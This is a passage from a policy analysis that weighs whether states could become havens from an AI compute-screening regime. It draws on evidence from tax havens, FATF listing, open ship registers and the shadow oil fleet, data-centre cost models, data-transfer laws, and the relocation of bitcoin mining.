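FATCA avoided much of the doubt that weakens threats between governments, because its penalty falls on banks and the payer applies it automatically. No minister has to decide each time whether to punish a friendly state. Large banks also could not realistically give up American securities. A compute regime could copy this by making chip sellers refuse any provider that does not screen its customers. The pressure would be weaker in one respect, because a bank loses 30% of every payment until it complies, while a provider keeps the chips it already has.

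FATCA also helped to produce the CRS, because other governments wanted what FATCA was giving the United States. Unlike FATCA, the CRS has no withholding tax. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a law journal article, argues that adding one would bring in more countries, and that the United States should join too. However, it is hard to see who would impose such a penalty on the United States.

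The Financial Action Task Force, which Egan and Heim use as a model for a compute regime, cannot issue fines and relies on publicity. Its grey list names countries that have agreed to correct weaknesses under closer monitoring. Its black list names the few countries that it considers a serious danger, and it asks members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. Listing harms a country by making foreign banks and investors more cautious.

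Estimates of the damage from grey-listing vary. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found a milder effect on international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, and the number they sent did not change. Countries are often listed when investors have other reasons to leave, so the larger estimate may partly reflect those reasons.

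Listing also matters less to a country with plenty of its own capital. The task force put the United Arab Emirates on the grey list in March 2022 and took it off in February 2024, after the government tightened enforcement. The listing seems to have encouraged reform, but the country continued to grow as a financial centre. A list of states that fail to screen compute customers would probably put more pressure on a government that needs foreign loans to build data centres than on one with a large sovereign wealth fund.

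### Which states become havens

*Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) found that about 15% of countries were tax havens and that these tended to be small, rich and well governed. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the probability of being a haven rose from 26% with governance as good as Brazil's to 61% with governance as good as Portugal's. The paper also found that low taxes attracted much more American investment to well-governed countries than to badly governed ones. A badly governed state therefore gains little from cutting its tax rate, because investors do not trust it with their money.

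This should apply even more strongly to data centres, because an owner who loses confidence in a government cannot move the building the way a depositor can withdraw money. Investors will want reliable courts, steady electricity and some assurance that the next government will not seize the site or change the terms. If compute havens appear, they are more likely to be competent states that investors trust than failed states. Konrad and Stolper's model supports this, since customers come only if they expect the haven to keep its promises.

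But such states are also easier to influence, because they usually have banks, exporters and other foreign investors to protect and so stand to lose more from a dispute with the United States or Europe. A country of half a million people can hold a trillion dollars of deposits in a few office buildings, but it may not have the power stations to run a frontier cluster. The small, well-governed states that do best as tax havens may therefore make poor compute havens, while larger countries with spare power may be less trustworthy or less willing to depend on one controversial industry.

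### The global minimum tax and the American exemption

Governments have also tried to remove the incentive to undercut other countries' tax rates. In 2021, more than 140 countries and territories agreed that large multinational groups should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a subsidiary pays only 5%, the host country can collect the remaining 10 percentage points. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect them. The host therefore gains little from a low rate, because another country can collect the difference.

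A screening regime could work similarly if a provider's home country required it to run the same checks at all its data centres, including those abroad. A state outside the regime would then gain nothing by offering that provider an exemption.

The tax agreement has large exceptions, however. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that a 15% minimum without exceptions would have raised revenue equal to more than 9% of global corporate tax revenue, but that the version governments adopted would raise less than 5%. One exception, which matters particularly for data centres, lets companies exclude profits equal to 8% of their physical assets and 10% of their payroll in a country in the first year. A group with a $10 billion data centre in a country with no corporate tax could exclude $800 million of profit, and so avoid $120 million of the minimum tax that year. The allowance rewards companies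 for moving real equipment to low-tax countries, whereas earlier tax planning often moved only paper profits.

The United States obtained another exception. It supported the agreement in 2021 but never enacted the rules. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the backstop against American companies. It dropped the idea after the other G7 countries agreed in June to exempt groups with American parents. In January 2026 the wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD accepted a "side-by-side" system. Other countries can no longer apply the parent-company and backstop rules to US-based groups, on the ground that the United States has its own minimum tax. Host countries can still charge those groups a domestic top-up.

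A low-tax host without such a top-up has thus regained some ability to attract American groups, which include the largest hyperscalers. Only the US minimum tax now limits what they can save there. The agreement survived, perhaps only because of the exemption, but the United States obtained its own terms. It did much the same with bank data, demanding full reports from other countries while giving less in return. Countries negotiating a compute regime should expect the United States to ask for similar treatment, whether or not it joins.

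### Where the comparison fails

A bank deposit can move in a day, whereas a data centre takes years to build and needs land, chips and a grid connection. The 11% falls in haven deposits are therefore no guide to how many data centres would move, and law-abiding customers would probably respond less than depositors did. The tax evidence applies better to renting existing capacity, because a customer can send work to an outside state with spare chips almost as easily as a saver changes banks.

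The same figures may be too low for barred customers. Most evaders left their money where it was after 2009, probably because treaties that provided for information exchange on request gave the authorities only a small chance of catching them. A blacklisted developer cannot stay with a provider that screens its customers.

Savers can also divide their money among many small havens, while a frontier training run needs one large cluster. Hidden wealth is hard to count, so economists have to infer it from gaps in international accounts. A large data centre is easier to detect because it is a visible building that uses a lot of power, and its chips come from a few manufacturers. Governments trying to limit a compute haven would have a good chance of knowing its location and rough size, even if they could not tell who was using it.

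## The record of open ship registers

Ships are a closer comparison for data centres than bank deposits are, because they are large, expensive and easy to count. For about a century, some states have earned money by registering foreigners' ships under lighter rules than the owners would face at home. Other governments have mostly tolerated these registers and inspected the ships when they come into port. This has worked fairly well for ordinary merchant ships and badly for tankers carrying sanctioned oil.

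### How a ship gets its flag

A ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the state that registered it, whose flag it flies. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registration, according to *Flags of inconvenience* by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group that tracks Russian oil exports. Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define one. A state with an open register can therefore accept a ship whose owner, crew and cargo have never been there.

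Panama began to attract American ships in the early 1920s, some of them passenger liners whose owners wanted to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with help from a former US Secretary of State. The Marshall Islands followed around 1990, when civil war was making Liberia a risky choice. Owners paid low fees and little or no tax on their ships' profits, and they could hire crews from any country at that country's wages. Some also liked the secrecy, since the registered owner could be a shell company.

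Open registers charge shipowners a fee to join, a yearly fee based on the ship's size, and fees for certificates and surveys. Often a private company runs the register and keeps part of the income. Around 2000, Liberia's government received about $20 million a year from its register, a small sum for one of the largest fleets in the world but a large part of the country's very small budget. Running the register cost Liberia almost nothing, since it needed only some staff and a database.

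UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the UN trade body's statistical summary, puts the carrying capacity of the world's ships at 2.5 billion tons at the start of 2026. Liberia had registered 447 million tons, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45% of the total. Singapore and Hong Kong brought the top five's share to 58%. The largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan.

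### What happens when a ship reaches port

A country may inspect any ship that visits its ports, whatever the ship's flag. European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), and countries around the Pacific have a similar agreement, the Tokyo MoU.

When a ship is due in port, a shared database rates its risk from its age, type, owner, flag and past inspections. Officers board high-risk ships about every six months but may leave low-risk ones for up to three years. They check the certificates first, then things such as the fire doors, lifeboats, engine room and crew contracts. If they find serious defects, they detain the ship until the owner repairs them. An owner who earns $20,000 a day from a ship loses $200,000 in ten days of detention and also pays for the repairs.

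According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found defects in 60% of inspections, detained 688 ships (4.2% of inspections) and banned 19 from their ports. Most of the 45 bans since 2023 followed repeated detentions, and most of the others followed an owner's failure to take a ship to a repair yard as promised.

The Paris MoU then ranks each flag by its ships' detentions over three years. It treats 7% as an acceptable detention rate and allows a margin for chance, which for N inspections is 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93). A flag with fewer detentions than 7% of N minus the margin goes on the white list, one with more than 7% of N plus the margin goes on the black list, and the rest are grey. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so 7% is 401 and the margin is 32. Its 338 detentions were below the white-list limit of 369. South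 Korea had a lower detention rate, 4.1% against Panama's 5.9%, but it is on the grey list because its 219 inspections are too few to rule out chance.

A ship cannot count as low-risk unless its flag is on the white list and has gone through an audit by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. A bad ranking therefore means more inspections for every owner under that flag, even those who look after their ships, and gives them a reason to complain to the register or leave it.

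Port states can also apply a treaty's standards to visiting ships whose flag state has not ratified it. The main conventions on safety, pollution and seafarers' working conditions each oblige ratifying states to do this, under a clause on "no more favourable treatment". If a country stays out of the labour convention so that its shipowners can save on crew accommodation, its ships still have to meet the convention's standards in any port where the government has ratified and inspects, so owners who trade there save nothing. The clause does not need the outside state's consent, because it governs only what port states do in their own harbours.

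### How far standards rose

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre compared the registers' safety, environmental and labour standards over several decades. New open registers usually started with low standards. Many then raised them because port inspectors, trade unions and the companies that hire ships made it expensive to fly a low-standard flag. Others kept their standards low and earned their income from owners of old ships who could not get a better flag. DeSombre found no general race to the bottom. Standards rose where someone could exclude individual ships from something their owners wanted.

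The latest Paris figures fit this account. In the table, all the flags except Norway and the United Kingdom belong to open registers.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Share ending in detention | Paris MoU list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 2.5% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 3.2% | White |
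| Liberia | 6,319 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 31.9% | Black |

Malta and the Bahamas do about as well as the United Kingdom, while inspectors detain nearly a third of the Cameroonian ships they board. The white list is not very demanding, though. Its limit is 7%, so Panama qualifies even though its detention rate is well above the average for all flags. The comparison is also rough, because inspectors pick out ships they already suspect and detain some types more often than others. In 2025 they detained 6.8% of general cargo ships and 2.0% of container ships, so a flag with many old cargo ships will look worse however well it runs its register.

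The shipowners' association rates the large registers more favourably. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each have at most one bad mark on 19 criteria, which include inspection records and treaty ratification. Many of the association's members use these flags, so I trust the detention figures more.

Evidence on accidents is thinner. The Tokyo MoU says that casualty rates in its region have fallen and that they correlate strongly with detention rates, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. The correlation is some reason to treat detentions as a measure of safety, but it covers the whole region and does not show which flags lose the most ships. In Europe, the detention rate rose from 3.0% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2025, and the Paris MoU found no single kind of defect behind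 the increase.

Panama shows how the pressure works on a large register. It had slipped to the Paris MoU grey list and returned to the white list in July 2026. According to MarineLink's *Panama Reinstated on Paris MoU White List* (2026), Panama now inspects its riskier ships before they reach Paris MoU ports, monitors those with a history of defects, and checks ships more strictly before accepting them. It also set age limits and removed ships that carried sanctioned oil. Lloyd's List reported that its fleet shrank by only 1.9%. Liberia, also on the white list, has grown quickly since 2018. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) says business is moving towards the most trusted flags, and the registers now advertise round-the-clock service, predictable prices and a good inspection record. Most owners evidently want a cheap flag that will not get their ships detained, so a state that wants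 their business has to enforce some rules.

### The fleet that carries sanctioned oil

In shipping, owners who carry sanctioned oil are the equivalent of the customers that compute screening would bar. Insurance Journal's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026) counts almost 1,500 tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil. The data company Windward counts more than 2,100 ships in sanctioned trades of all kinds, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026). The world has about 62,000 merchant ships above 1,000 gross tons, so even the larger count is only around 3% of that fleet.

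At first many of these ships used ordinary open registers. CREA found that 46 registers had flagged tankers in Russia's "shadow" fleet since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It also found that the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body, classes half of those registers as flags of convenience. In 2025 the EU, Britain and the United States sanctioned hundreds of individual ships and pressed the registers to drop them. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned tanker in the Russian trade, and Panama removed almost two-thirds, according to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026). Palau's ships have a poor safety record, so a register that gives in on sanctions can still be lax about other things, such as safety.

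New registers took the business. By September 2025, six registers that had flagged no Russian oil tankers before the invasion had a total of 162 shadow vessels. The Comoros and Gambia gained many more shadow vessels that year but lost most of them within months, after the EU and Britain sanctioned the company that runs the Comoros register. allAfrica's *Can Cameroon Reclaim Its Maritime Flag After Shadow Fleet Abuse?* (2026) reports that Cameroon, also under EU pressure, has decided to strike off several ships. These registers had almost nothing to build, so they could open and close quickly.

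Other owners have claimed flags they had no right to fly. Since June 2025, 24 tankers carrying Russian oil have claimed the flag of Malawi, which has no such register. Fraudsters had set up a website and got themselves listed as a contact in the IMO's database. A ship with a false flag has no valid insurance and is legally stateless, so any country's warships may board it on the high seas. After a series of boardings and detentions, the number of Russia's shadow tankers under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026. But false flagging has kept growing elsewhere. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO knew of 587 falsely flagged ships of all kinds in November 2026, up from 529 in April.

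Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 tankers moved to Russia's own flag, and 87% of them were already under sanctions. Monthly additions reached 25 in December 2025, the month the United States seized a tanker off Venezuela, and dropped to three in June 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* (2026) suggests that Russia may not want to take in the whole fleet, because it would lose the concealment that foreign flags provided.

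The pressure did change who carried the oil. Lin (2026), in *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat*, reports that Chinese companies' shipments from Russian ports fell from 24.7 million barrels in January 2026 to 20.2 million in June, after some registers had tightened their rules. Russian companies' shipments rose to 18.7 million barrels in June, the most since October 2023.

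Port inspection could do little about this trade, because the tankers load in Russia and unload in countries that do not apply Western sanctions. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port and so escape its inspections. European governments have turned to their navies instead. On 1 December 2026, an EU force boarded the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. Boarding a Russian-flagged tanker is harder, because it has a nationality and the Russian navy can protect it.

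The record of open ship registers only partly supports the theory of the last haven. As the established registers withdrew, others took on the customers they had dropped. But no single register gained a monopoly, because opening one costs so little. The hardest register to close was that of a government that registers ships to keep its own oil exports moving, so sanctions on the register's fee income would do little to deter it.

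### Ports and flags as political weapons

The United States has considered using its control over access to American trade to penalise lax ship registers. In May 2025 the Federal Maritime Commission opened an inquiry into foreign registers and the owners who use them (*Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions*, 2025). The commission, which regulates ocean shipping in US foreign trade, can impose remedies when foreign practices harm that trade. It was worried about a "race to the bottom", in which countries compete by lowering their standards, as gCaptain's *U.S. FMC Launches Investigation into Flags of Convenience Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2025) reports. It had received about 40 comments by the August deadline, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025). The commission appears not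 to have issued any findings since.

By 2026 the commission was defending Panama's register, the best-known open register. Chinese ports had begun to detain far more Panamanian ships, including 140 in May. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reports that Laura DiBella, the commission's new chair, thought China was punishing Panama for taking two canal ports away from a Hong Kong company. China denied this and said the ships had been involved in incidents with fishing vessels. Newsroom Panama's *China Loosens Controls on Panamanian-Flagged Ships* (2026) reports that detentions fell to 16 in July, according to figures published before the month ended, while Panama and China were negotiating a new shipping agreement. By then many owners had moved their ships to other flags. Chinese owners were the largest group, and they chose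 the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands.

DiBella may be right about the motive, since defects on Panamanian ships are unlikely to have multiplied and vanished within a few months. An inspection system lets whoever runs it hurt another country while appearing to enforce safety rules. Governments that suspect that a compute-screening regime serves American interests would see the same danger in letting one country decide which customers pass.

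### What could do the work of the port

A ship earns money by carrying goods into harbours, where officials can board and detain it. A data centre delivers its services over a network, where customs officers cannot tell the output of a training run from other encrypted traffic. A screening state could forbid its own companies to rent from data centres that do not screen customers, but the ban would not bind a barred developer from another country. Blocking the host country's connection would probably also harm its ordinary internet users.

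The best substitute for the port is the supply of new chips. The governments that control it could copy the shipping clause by requiring any data centre that wants advanced chips to screen its customers, whether or not its own government has joined the regime. Staying out would then bring no advantage to a host that depended on those chips. The supplier governments could also rank hosts by their record, supplying data centres in well-run countries quickly and requiring those in badly run countries to pass an inspection first.

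Chip deliveries give inspectors far fewer opportunities than port visits, however. A ship that visits European ports four times a year for 20 years gives inspectors 80 opportunities, while a data centre that replaces its chips every five years gives them four. Between deliveries, the data centre's owner could stop screening customers without immediate penalty. Suppliers could partly make up for this by tying repairs, spare parts and software updates to continued screening. Customer records are also harder to check than a ship's fire doors, because an operator can leave a customer out of the records it shows an inspector.

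A second possibility is to check models when they are sold. A developer that trains a model in a compute haven may still want to sell it in Europe or America, and governments there could require it to disclose where the training took place and who checked it. This would not affect a developer that sells only at home or keeps the model for itself, just as port inspection does not affect a tanker that never visits the ports where inspections take place.

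Data centres are easier to control than ships in one respect, because they cannot change jurisdiction by re-registering. Shipowners left Panama's register within about three months of trouble in Chinese ports. If a country hosting data centres joined a screening regime, it would risk losing future projects and some renters, but the existing buildings would stay. A data centre also cannot falsely claim to be in Malawi, as a ship can falsely claim to be registered there.

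Port inspection can also work despite failures that might defeat a compute regime. If inspectors find serious defects on 4% of ships, most cargo still travels safely, whereas a single large unscreened cluster could defeat a regime for frontier training. Hosting such a cluster would be much harder than registering a tanker, though. Russia could register its own sanctioned tankers by adding their names to a list, but a government that wanted to host a barred AI developer would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and the power to run them.

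## Cost models and location studies: what moves data-centre investment

A state that stays out of a screening regime can spare data-centre owners the cost of checking their customers, but how much that is worth to owners depends on what else they consider when they choose a country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, models the finances of an AI data centre in ten countries. It finds that the speed of getting a data centre running matters more than taxes or the price of electricity; the cost of screening is tiny by comparison.

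### What a year's delay costs

The model's data centre draws 100 megawatts, which is large but no longer enough to train a frontier AI model. A hyperscaler owns it, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. The model adds up twelve years of rental income, subtracts costs and taxes, and adds an estimate of what the business will be worth at the end. It discounts future money at about 6% a year. In the United States, the total is roughly $10 billion.

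The table shows how much of this value the owner would lose from various changes. The last column converts each loss into weeks of delay, at $10.6 million a week (a year's loss divided by 52).

| Change to a US data centre | Loss | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Opening one year later | $550 million | 52 weeks |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million | 42 weeks |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million | 32 weeks |
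| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million | 16 weeks |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million | 6 weeks |
| Cooling in a hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million | 6 weeks |

The data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, but a year's delay costs the owner only $550 million because the owner still earns most of that income later and also buys the chips later. As a rough check, $10 billion received a year late is worth about $566 million less at a discount rate of 6%. The loss may be larger for a company that develops its own models, because it would also fall behind its competitors.

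Electricity costs the owner under 5% of annual revenue in the model's American case, so it matters less than many governments assume. Chips and other computer equipment make up about 80% of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour also save little.

Time to power, the time from a data centre's approval until its chips are running, varies widely between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries they cover take between two and three years. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. American developers often avoid the queue for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, which cuts the estimated time from 30 months to 18.

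The United Arab Emirates ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, without accounting for war in the Gulf. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, while India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. A government that wants data centres therefore has most to gain from speeding up permits and grid connections.

The model has important weaknesses, many of which Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. They relied mainly on public data, although much of the relevant information is confidential. For the United States, they had start dates for 20 large projects, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 on the grid. They lengthened both figures because queues are growing and their sample probably over-represented fast projects. They had fewer examples for other countries and describe their confidence there as moderate to low.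 Their 39-month estimate for India's grid relies heavily on two projects by one company.

The model's assumption that rental prices are the same in every country may matter more than any of this. A check of actual cloud prices found most of the countries within a 10% band, but a 5% increase in revenue raises the data centre's value by about 8.5%, which is more than a year's delay takes away. Ordinary price differences could therefore change the ranking. The finding that delay is expensive is more reliable than the exact order of the countries.

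### What screening costs by comparison

The model does not include customer screening, but the US Department of Commerce (2024) estimated what its proposed rule would cost American providers. It assumed that each firm would have to check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, and that each check would take an operations manager 20 minutes and cost $39. Firms would also need 80 hours to design a screening programme, and would then have to update it up to three times a year, certify it annually, train foreign resellers and process reports on AI training.

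The department estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many firms the rule would cover. The low figure is for 25 providers, and the high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, for 1,837 firms in all. Adding up the department's figures for a single firm gives a much narrower range, from about $18,000 to $97,000 a year.

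If the Carnegie data centre had to bear the whole $97,000 a year itself, the cost over twelve years, discounted at 6%, would be about $0.8 million. A day's delay costs about $1.5 million, so screening would cost the owner about as much as opening half a day late. At the low estimate of the screening cost, the equivalent delay would be between two and three hours.

The department's estimate is probably too low for the largest companies. A cloud provider with a million new foreign customers a year would pay $39 million just to check their identities, although it could spread that over all its data centres. A regime that covered only frontier customers would avoid nearly all of this expense, but each check would take longer. If lawyers spent 200 hours a year on each of ten large customers, at the department's rate of $157 an hour, the annual cost would be $314,000. Over twelve years, that would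 still cost less than a two-day delay.

Even if $97,000 were too low by a factor of 100, screening would cost about $81 million over the life of the data centre. That is less than 1% of the data centre's value, and about as much as an eight-week delay would cost. A state that can issue a building permit two months faster could therefore join the regime and still offer owners as good a deal as before. India's tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could save a data centre of this size more than half a billion dollars, is a far stronger attraction than an exemption from screening.

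Screening would become expensive if it caused delays. In the model, opening three months late costs $178 million, so a government that made every large customer wait three months for approval would impose a cost hundreds of times greater than the cost of the paperwork. Providers could avoid most of the delay by checking customers while the data centre is still under construction, since large customers usually order well in advance. A regime could also set a deadline for the government's decisions. Without a deadline, a state might have a good commercial reason to stay out of the regime.

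The department's cost tables leave out lost customers, which ITIF warned about and which would matter more than administrative costs. If value falls with revenue at the same rate as it rises, losing 1% of revenue would reduce a data centre's value by about $170 million, equivalent to a 16-week delay. Nobody has shown that screening would drive away even 1% of revenue, but a government should worry most about this loss, which depends on whether customers have a good alternative.

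In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks in the American proposal but advised the government not to require the proposed monitoring of AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Identity checks are routine for most companies, but a developer may have commercial reasons to keep its training plans secret from a foreign government. If allied countries monitored training too, the developer would gain little by moving to one of them.

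### What barred customers might pay

How much a barred customer would pay to avoid a check depends on how badly it needs the computing. That amount can't be estimated from the cost of checking customers, whether its provider needs 20 minutes or 200 hours to find its name on a blacklist.

The Carnegie model gives a rough idea of what such customers could be worth to an owner. If they paid 5% more than the market price for the whole data centre throughout its life, its value would rise by about $850 million, enough to offset roughly a year and a half of slower construction. If the effect stayed proportional, a 20% premium would be worth far more than anything else in the table. A country with slow permits and expensive power could then compete for this business, despite being a poor choice for ordinary customers.

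While chips are scarce, a barred customer is worth only the premium it pays above the market price, because the owner could rent the same chips to a law-abiding customer at that price. When demand is weak, a barred customer is worth more because it may use machines that would otherwise sit idle. The model assumes customers use 70% of capacity on average.

But the owner would have to collect the premium for many years and keep its chip supply throughout. If it replaces its chips every four years, it needs two more deliveries after the first to complete the model's twelve years. If suppliers refused to deliver, it would be renting out old chips at falling prices. The host government would receive only part of the gain, through taxes and other payments, while a cut-off in chip supply could hurt the whole country. An owner might therefore want to serve barred customers when its government does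 not want it to.

### What happened when countries tightened data laws

Evidence from actual investment is harder to find because no country has yet adopted a screening regime for frontier computing. The closest substitute is probably evidence from laws that restrict sending personal data abroad. These laws also create legal work for companies that use data centres, and some governments adopted them years before others.

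Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, examined data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to rate each country's legal restrictions on data transfers from 0 (none) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, scores 4, and 71 countries had adopted a law at least that strict by 2024. The researchers compared openings before and after each such law with openings in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did.

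On average, a country gained about 0.7 more data centres a year after tightening its law, an increase of 21%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or a substantial fall. The increase was clearest in countries whose industries are close to final consumers, such as retail and entertainment, and so handle more personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 more sites a year, a third more than before. Richer countries also seemed to gain, but the evidence is weaker. Countries with industries further from consumers showed almost no change.

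Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain the increase with a model in which the law requires companies to do a minimum share of their computing at home. Suppose a country's companies use 100 units of computing and buy 80 of them abroad, where prices are lower. A new law requires them to do half at home. Their average costs rise, so they cut their total use to 90 units, but 45 of those are now domestic instead of 20, which more than doubles demand for local data centres. If local computing is too expensive, however, total use may fall so far that local demand falls too.

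Several checks support this account. The increase did not begin before the laws took effect, and it was larger where the laws were stricter. Openings in neighbouring countries did not change, so there is no sign that data centres moved there to escape the rules or that the new sites would otherwise have opened there. The laws also had no apparent effect on Bitcoin-mining sites, which do not handle personal data, so it is less likely that the laws merely coincided with a general effort to attract data centres.

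The main result is somewhat fragile. When Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for having tested six groups of countries, the increase in consumer-oriented economies was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they limited the influence of extreme values. A second database, which records power capacity, shows an increase of 79 megawatts a year in those economies, where the average before the laws was 17. That increase seems too large, and the database counts later expansions as if they had been there from the start. The study is better evidence that strict laws did not drive data centres away than that they reliably attract them.

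Even this reassurance applies only partly to screening. A data-transfer law ties demand to the country that passes it. A French retailer that wants to use its French customers' data has to process it in Europe or meet extra conditions for sending it elsewhere, so it can't escape the law by moving its computing out of France. Screening creates no such tie, so a Brazilian developer that dislikes French checks can avoid them by renting compute in another country. The laws in the study therefore drive some business away and attract other business, while screening only drives it away.

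Checks on models at the point of sale could create a similar tie. Developers that wanted to sell in Europe, for instance, would have a reason to use data centres that screen customers, wherever the data centres were.

The study also counts buildings, not AI chips. Most data centres in it store files, run websites or process business records, and many need to be near their users. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that frontier training needs specialised chips available in only some places, so a data law could bring in ordinary data centres and leave a country as dependent as before on foreign computing for AI. A frontier customer is freer to choose a distant country, because a training run does not have to respond to users within a fraction of a second. The study did not test for moves between distant regions.

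Consistent with the Carnegie model, data-centre openings also rose more in countries that generated more electricity, although these countries tended to be richer too. A law can create demand for local computing, but the country still needs enough power to meet it.

### Where the bitcoin miners went

Computing can also move very quickly when a government forces it out. Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. China was the centre of bitcoin mining until its government banned it in 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the country had more than 75% of the world's mining power in September 2019. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), published earlier that year, found that China's share was already falling sharply before the ban.

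In June 2021 the computing power of the whole bitcoin network fell by 38%, roughly China's remaining share. Chinese miners had evidently switched off their machines at about the same time. Between the end of April and the end of August, the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that by late December the network's computing power had more than tripled from its June low and almost returned to its level before China's ban.

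The table combines the Cambridge figures for 2021 and 2022 with a later industry estimate from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. The estimate may not be strictly comparable with the Cambridge figures.

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| China | about 0% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% | under 3% |
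| Russia | 11% | 4.7% | 15.5% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% | under 3% |

China's apparent recovery shows how difficult it is to locate computing from internet connections. Its recorded share of the world's mining jumped from zero to 22% in September 2021, too fast for miners to have built new sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that many of the miners who seemed to have left had stayed in China and hidden their location behind foreign internet addresses, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Germany and Ireland each appeared to have more than 4% of the total in August 2021, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. A screening regime that relied on customers' internet addresses would be easy to fool in the same way.

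Many miners did move, however, and the United States gained the most. It had cheap power, available sites and, in several states, favourable laws. A government can benefit from another country's ban just by allowing the business, without being unusually lax. AI developers would have fewer options if the United States and its allies barred them.

### How Kazakhstan changed its mind

Kazakhstan behaved more like a haven. It had spare electricity, and its government offered generous tax incentives and rebates to miners leaving China, as an executive at the mining company Foundry told the news site Blockworks. But as they arrived, the government was preparing to tax them. A law of June 2021 charged them 1 tenge, about a quarter of a US cent, for every kilowatt-hour they used from January 2022, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*.

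Repeated power cuts followed in late 2021, and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to stop work. The government raised taxes again and began to close unregistered sites. Kazakhstan's computing power fell by only 9% between October and January, so its share of the world total shrank mostly because other countries grew faster.

Kazakhstan tightened its restrictions on crypto miners in February 2023. Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023) explains that miners needed a three-year licence and had to buy electricity within a quota. From 2024 they had to sell at least half of their new coins through exchanges licensed in the country's financial centre, rising to three-quarters from 2025. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan's President Signs Legislation to Limit Energy Usage of Crypto Mining* (2023) adds that miners could take power from the national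 grid only when there was a surplus, and had to bid against one another for it. Miners using imported, renewable or off-grid power were exempt from this limit.

By mid-2024 Kazakhstan had less than 3% of the mining in a survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The survey covered about half of the world's mining and probably gave too much weight to American companies, but Kazakhstan's share fell too far for that to explain the whole decline.

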